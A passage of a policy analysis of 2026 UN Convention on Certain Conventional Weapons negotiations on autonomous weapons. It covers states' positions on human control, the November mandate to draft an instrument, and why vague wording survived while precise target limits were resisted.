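Governments described the result very differently a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. The chair called it "a monumental result" and listed its contents: a characterisation of autonomous weapons, prohibitions drawn from existing law, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. The American delegate praised the paragraphs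 on control and judgement as critical advances. Austria said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted.

Panama regretted that the report left out the reference to ethical considerations and some of the practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Italy was satisfied that the report contained measures to put those concepts into practice. Both can be right if the negotiators kept some measures and cut others.

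One of the cuts apparently concerned weapons that change their own mission parameters. On the last afternoon, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on these parameters. The following week, France listed limits on a weapon's ability to modify them among the missing elements. If those limits were cut on the final evening, the report lost its main protection against software that broadens its own target profile after launch. France also noted the absence of rules on legal reviews for modified weapons, and the United States agreed that this subject needed more time.

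Türkiye's statement that afternoon shows that the agreed text may bind states very little. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing law, that the text does not require constant direct control, and that "must" refers only to duties each state already has. This understanding does not bind the other states, but those that supported the consensus could not later claim to be surprised by it.

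### The mandate of November 2026

The September report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. France preferred one but said it would accept whatever could win consensus. Switzerland aimed for a legally binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments. Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding treaty. Panama said that if states merely repeated the old mandate, the group should meet for five days at most.

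The conference agreed on a compromise on 21 November. According to Jurist, the group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had sought a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

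The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots said that the decision delayed a ban on autonomous weapons against people. The group must now draft an instrument, where before it had to draft only the elements of one. But the campaigners accepted a weak text in exchange for negotiations, and this has brought less than they hoped. They put off their demands on target classes until treaty negotiations, and the conference has not promised a treaty.

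States could still take the talks outside the CCW, as they did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. South Africa, India and Russia all warned against this. South Africa wants a treaty but fears that separate processes would deepen divisions, while Russia sees no need for new prohibitions. Panama mentioned the alternative of using the CCW's own Article 8 procedure, which a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had raised.

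### What governments require of themselves

Until states agree on an instrument, existing law and each government's own policy set the limits. Several delegations want states to keep much of their discretion. Russia says states should decide the specific forms of human control. The United States regards the list of measures as options, because states have different legal obligations and implement them differently. India and South Korea also see the measures as examples. India would like states to use the group to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

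National rules already differ on which weapons count as autonomous. The "semi-autonomous" class in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Watts described to the British Parliament, depends on a person having already chosen the target category. Under the chair's reading in Geneva, a homing munition in that class would count as autonomous if its crew chose only a type of vehicle and left the munition to find one, but not if they chose a particular convoy.

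The German army paper that Brehm criticised based its proposed ban on what a weapon targets. A weapon that hunts for tanks by itself would fall outside that ban, but its status under the American directive would depend on how its crew had chosen the targets.

Governments can also change their own policies without other countries' agreement. American rules on landmines have changed back and forth with new presidents, so a national limit gives other countries little assurance about how an army will fight in ten years. While it is in force, it can still restrain that army more than a general phrase in an international text, because officers have to follow it as an order.

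### Why the general phrase survived

Governments kept the general wording on human control because they could accept it while interpreting it differently. The United States interprets control as including automated measures. Ireland thinks it should include the capacity to act on a judgement while the weapon operates. Türkiye accepted the wording on the understanding that it changes nothing.

A list of permitted targets leaves less room for this. An officer can compare the rule "only military objectives by nature" with the army's weapons and see what the army would lose. For example, a force would have to give up using drones to find requisitioned lorries after the drones lose their radio links. Under the phrase "control and human judgment", the same force can argue that its commander exercised indirect control by choosing the area, the hour and the label "truck". A target limit also affects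 armies unequally, since an army that expects to fight under heavy jamming gives up more than one that does not expect to fight.

This explanation fits the restriction to military objects, but it fits the rest of the record less well. "Types of targets" stayed in the list of measures through June, July and August without much resistance. Italy supported it on 1 September, and even Russia's proposed rewrite kept it, with the words "can be limited". India wanted only to replace "restricting" with "adjusting". The cap on strikes, Ireland's "throughout the operation" and the rule on changing mission parameters, all specific demands about human control, also met resistance. Governments accepted target limits as an option but resisted precise requirements for human control, so the disagreement was over whether a rule would oblige an army to change something.

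The United States asked for a longer, more detailed list of measures from which states could choose, which is consistent with its complaint that nobody agrees on what "human control" means. Such a list can help only an army that wants to comply. Ireland and Egypt wanted a shorter list that every state would have to follow.

The consensus rule strengthens this pattern. It gives states that want to keep a weapon a veto in the CCW, which keeps them in the talks but weakens the text. Many governments accepted a precise ban on mines in 1997, but only outside the CCW and mostly without the states that most wanted to keep them.

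The November mandate may make precise rules harder to agree on, because governments will spend 2027 and 2028 negotiating wording without knowing whether it will bind them. A cautious delegation will assume that any sentence might become law and resist anything that would take a weapon away from its army. Had states first agreed that the instrument would be voluntary, some might have accepted a restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature as good practice. If they had agreed to make it binding, they could have bargained over exemptions, such as one for defending ships and bases.
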